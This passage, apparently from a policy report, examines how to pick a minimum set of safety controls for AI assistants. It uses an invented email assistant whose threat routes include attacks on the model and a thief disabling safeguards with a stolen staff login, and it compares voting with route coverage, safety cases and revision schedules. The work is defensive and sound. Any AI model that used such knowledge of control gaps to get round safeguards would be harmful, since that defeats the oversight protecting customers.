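4. A thief steals an employee's login and uses it to switch off the safeguards.

A panel of 100 people rates six controls.

| Control | Share rating it 7 to 9 | Routes it acts on |
|---|---|---|
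| A. Filter on the assistant's answers | 88% | 1, 2 |
| B. Testing before each release | 84% | 1, 2 |
| C. Customer approves each email before it goes | 79% | 2, 3 |
| D. Filter on what the assistant reads | 74% | 1, 3 |
| E. Phishing-resistant login for staff | 58% | 4 |
| F. Logs, with alerts for unusual activity | 52% | 3, 4 |

A 70% threshold selects controls A to D, which are sensible, but none acts on route 4. The panellists may not have misjudged any single control. Perhaps most of them were AI specialists who thought of staff logins as ordinary office security. The threshold applies to each control separately, so three controls that act on route 1 all pass while route 4 stays open.

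Two controls, A and F, are enough to cover every route once. But if the filter on answers fails, routes 1 and 2 are both open. Safety engineers often want protection against such single failures. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal.

Covering every route twice takes five controls. Only E and F act on route 4, so the set must include both. Together they also cover route 3 once. That leaves five gaps: two on route 1, two on route 2 and one on route 3. Each remaining control fills at most two gaps, so at least three more are necessary, and any three of A to D are enough. No voting threshold would produce such a set, because F is the lowest-rated control and any threshold low enough to admit it would admit all six.

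To compare the sets, suppose 100 dangerous cases arrive by each route, every control misses 10% of the cases on its routes, and the misses are independent.

| Set | Times it covers routes 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Cases that get through, out of 400 | Protection kept, compared with all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (70% threshold) | 3, 3, 2, 0 | 101.2 | 75% |
| A, F | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 40 | 90% |
| A, B, C, E, F | 2, 3, 2, 2 | 3.1 | 99.5% |
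| All six | 3, 3, 3, 2 | 1.3 | 100% |

On these assumptions, two controls chosen for coverage protect better than the four most popular ones, unless route 4 is much less common than the others. If *x* cases arrive by route 4 and 100 by each of the other routes, A to D let through 1.2 + *x* cases, while A and F let through 30 + 0.1*x*, so the popular set is better when *x* is below 32. But a thief who reads the published list will see that route 4 is open, so *x* may not stay low.

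The organisers must still decide which of A to D to leave out. Going by the votes, they would drop D, but a removal test might change their minds. If companies use the same collection of attacks to build the filter on answers and to test the assistant before release, A and B would tend to miss the same new attacks. A set without D would then have little more than one layer of protection on route 1. Dropping B instead would be better, since A, C, D, E and F also cover every route at least twice.

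Double coverage will burden the smallest companies most. The organisers could require it only for routes that might kill or ruin someone, and accept a single control where the worst result is minor, such as an embarrassing email. They should decide this before they see the scores.

### Whether a minimum becomes a ceiling

Companies that already do more than the minimum may cut back once they know how much is enough. In some economists' models, the best firms instead improve further so that customers can still tell them apart from the rest, while in others a minimum lowers their profits and drives them out of the market.

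*The Impact of Minimum Quality Standard Regulations on Nursing Home Staffing* (Bowblis and Ghattas, 2016) tested it on American nursing homes. In the early 2000s, New Mexico and Vermont introduced minimum staffing levels of 2.5 and 3 hours of nursing per resident per day, with little warning. The researchers followed 104 homes. They used homes that had been at or just above the new minimum as a comparison group for homes that had been below it and for homes that had been more than 10% above it.

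Relative to that middle group, the low-staffed homes added 0.31 hours per resident per day and the high-staffed homes cut 0.30. This supports the objection fairly strongly, but the minimum didn't become a literal ceiling. The high-staffed homes started about 0.9 hours above the requirement, so on average they stayed well above it. Some of the change may also be regression to the mean, since a home with unusually many nurses when the researchers classified it would probably have had fewer later anyway.

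After the cuts, the high-staffed homes got no worse on four measures of care, including pressure sores and the use of physical restraints, and they improved on two. The low-staffed homes showed no clear improvement. They had met the requirement partly by hiring nurse aides, the cheapest and least trained staff, and the share of their nursing staff who held a licence fell by about four percentage points. An AI company could similarly meet a requirement for independent audits by hiring the cheapest auditor who counts as "independent".

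The wording of the minimum seems to make a large difference. *Do Minimum Quality Standards Improve Quality?*, a study of US nursing homes from 1996 to 2005, found that requiring an extra half-hour of licensed nursing raised the quality of care by 25%, mainly because the worst homes improved. Requirements for direct-care staff had no significant effect, possibly because homes found ways around them. Bowblis and Brunt's *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?* (2024) found that after California raised its minimum in 2018, total staffing rose by 4.8% on average compared with neighbouring states, so cuts at the homes with the most staff didn't cancel out increases at those with the least. However, only about 70% of homes met a new requirement for nurse aides.

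Many clinical trials do not measure every outcome in the core outcome set for their condition, even though the set is meant as a minimum. *A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely* (Hughes, Clarke and Williamson, 2021) looked for studies of whether trials used 337 published sets, and found them for only 17. The share of trials that measured a full set ranged from none for gout to 82% for rheumatoid arthritis. Of the 11 sets with a study of full use, eight had at least one study that put the share at 20% or less. In trials of opioids for chronic pain, 99% measured pain but only 7% measured how patients got on with other people, although both were in the core set.

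These studies counted core outcomes but did not check whether researchers had stopped measuring anything else, so they can't settle whether core sets become ceilings. The few interviews on the subject suggest that this is a minor worry. Hughes, Williamson and Young (2022), in *In-depth qualitative interviews identified barriers and facilitators that influenced chief investigators’ use*, interviewed 13 people who had led British trials. One mentioned the danger that people would measure only the core outcomes. Several complained that core sets make trials longer and more tiring for patients.

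The arthritis set may have succeeded partly because American and European drug regulators endorsed it in the 1990s. Its use rose afterwards, and industry-funded trials were more likely to measure the full set. Endorsement isn't always enough, since use of a set for osteoarthritis fell over time, possibly because regulators' recommendations were inconsistent. But a minimum set of AI controls that no regulator, insurer or large customer asks for would probably be little used, as the gout set was.

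Some AI companies have already weakened their promises, even though there was no common minimum to lower them to. In February 2025, xAI promised to have outsiders attack its safeguards. According to Stelling and colleagues, the August version of its policy dropped that promise and replaced "would" with "may" in several places. Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from its threshold for automated AI research. It also added a provision that lets it consider, when deciding whether to release a model, how much the model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. These are changes to published policies, and the companies may be doing more in private. Still, if each company measures itself against its rivals, they can all lower their standards together, and a shared minimum would at least limit how far those standards fall.

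Companies could also do much more than any likely minimum would require. The median policy in that study scored 18%, while a company that adopted the best practices among the twelve would score 54%.

The best remedy is probably for a company to publish the controls it has beyond the minimum and explain its reasons whenever it drops one. Anthropic has done something like this. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy, from 2023, promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and published a long explanation. Critics may think the reasons are bad, but they know what changed and can dispute the explanation.

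How much the ceiling effect matters depends on which companies could cause the most harm. Among thousands of small companies with customer-service assistants, the most careless probably cause most of the harm, so improving their controls is worth it even if the most careful companies do somewhat less. But when a few companies train frontier models, one failure by a fairly careful company could outweigh everything else, so a minimum set shouldn't be the only requirement for them.

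### Safety cases as a rival

Some safety engineers would reject a fixed list in favor of a safety case, in which a developer argues, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a specific use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and they have since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

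*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. A company with the invented email assistant might set the objective that no outsider can make the assistant send a fraudulent message. It could argue that customers must approve every email, and cite as evidence a test in which attackers tried 1,000 times to get around the approval. The scope would be the current model and email only, so the company would need a new argument before letting the assistant make payments.

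A written argument has advantages over a list. The developer can choose whatever methods suit the system, and the argument can cover how the system's parts work together. A company with a very limited model might show that the model can't do serious harm and so needs few controls, while a list would require the same filter from everyone. Writing the argument down also helps people find its weak points, whereas a company with all five controls on a list may never have asked whether they are enough.

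A safety case can also become a bureaucratic exercise that approves what a company was going to do anyway, a failure that Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety". They think much of the existing work on AI is at risk of this because it focuses on showing that tests found nothing dangerous in a finished model. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not simply because it didn't crash in testing, so they think a safety case should begin with development and continue until the system is retired.

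They also object to a compromise in which regulators would collect good safety cases and turn the arguments into fixed standards. Safety cases are part of an approach to regulation that sets goals without prescribing how to meet them, so converting them into rules would remove the flexibility that justified them.

The best reply in defence of lists is that a company of twenty people may have nobody who can write a convincing safety case, and every safety case also needs somebody else who can judge it. If 10,000 small companies each submitted one and each review took an expert two days, the reviews would take about 90 years of working time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) raises concern about a shortage of organisations qualified to audit even the leading developers, though it predicts that enough demand would eventually produce them, as demand did for laboratories that test consumer products.

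Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that auditors should use defined criteria, and that a process too expensive for small developers would leave gaps across the market. She runs a company that sells such assessments, so she has an interest in having a standard to assess against.

Lists and safety cases suit different deployers, and they can be combined. A small company could follow the list without making a safety case. A frontier developer could be required to meet the list and also submit a safety case for independent review. Any company could replace a listed control if it showed, in a short safety case, that the substitute protected the same routes at least as well. An outside reviewer would have to approve the substitute, because otherwise companies could easily use this option to avoid expensive controls.

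The published map and test results are a rough safety case for a typical member of the class. They cover which harms the set is meant to prevent, how each control is supposed to help, and what evidence there is. Small companies can use this argument instead of writing their own. Its weakness is that no real company is exactly typical, so the definition of the class matters a lot.

### When to revise the set

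Medicine offers little guidance on when to revise a minimum set. *A core outcome set for adult cardiac surgery trials* notes that nobody had recommended who should review a core set or how often. One trial leader in the British interviews asked, "Who decides that a core outcome set I've developed is now obsolete?" The table shows that the AI industry moves much faster, although the entries cover different kinds of review.

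| What people review | How often |
|---|---|
| Core outcome sets whose developers planned a review | Typically every three to five years |
| Core set for preventing falls | After four years |
| Core set for adult heart surgery | Within two years |
| Microsoft's models, under its own policy | At least every six months |
| AI agents certified under AIUC-1, a private standard | Every three months |
| Anthropic's safety policy | From version 3.0 to 3.4 in under five months of 2026 |

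The first two rows come from *A core outcome set for evaluating the effectiveness of mixed-diagnosis falls prevention*, and the last from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the company's announcement of version 3.0. Four years would be far too long for AI controls. But if the list changed every month, small companies couldn't keep up and auditors would struggle to tell which version applied.

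The technical facts need reviewing more often than the panel's judgements. People's views on how bad a harm is, or how much inconvenience they will accept, probably change about as slowly in AI as in medicine, but facts about which filter stops which attack can change in weeks. Specialists could repeat the mapping and the tests every three months, and the full panel could vote again every year or two. Between votes, the coverage rule would determine whether a new test result changed the set.

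Some events should prompt a review straight away:

- A model used in the class reaches an ability that the organisers named in advance, such as a certain score on a hacking test.
- Someone suffers harm, or nearly does, by a route that is missing from the map or that the set was supposed to cover.
- A test finds that a control misses more than a stated share of attacks.
- A cheap and effective new control appears for a route that has only one.

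The first of these works like the capability thresholds in most of the company policies that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares. The last would also help protect companies from rulings like the one against the tugs without radios.

Frequent revision also gives companies more chances to press for weaker rules. It can strengthen rules too, as in April 2026, when Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers. To guard against weakening, the organisers could make it harder to remove a control than to add one. A small standing group might add a control within weeks of an incident, but removing one would require a removal test and then a vote of the full panel. The list would then tend to grow, so emergency additions should lapse after, say, six months unless the panel confirms them.

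Someone also has to notice when a trigger occurs. In the invented example, if thieves stole staff logins at three companies and none of the companies reported it, the organisers would still believe that route 4 was rare. The set therefore needs a duty to report incidents to whoever maintains it, even though reporting covers no route and might not have won 70% of the panel's votes.
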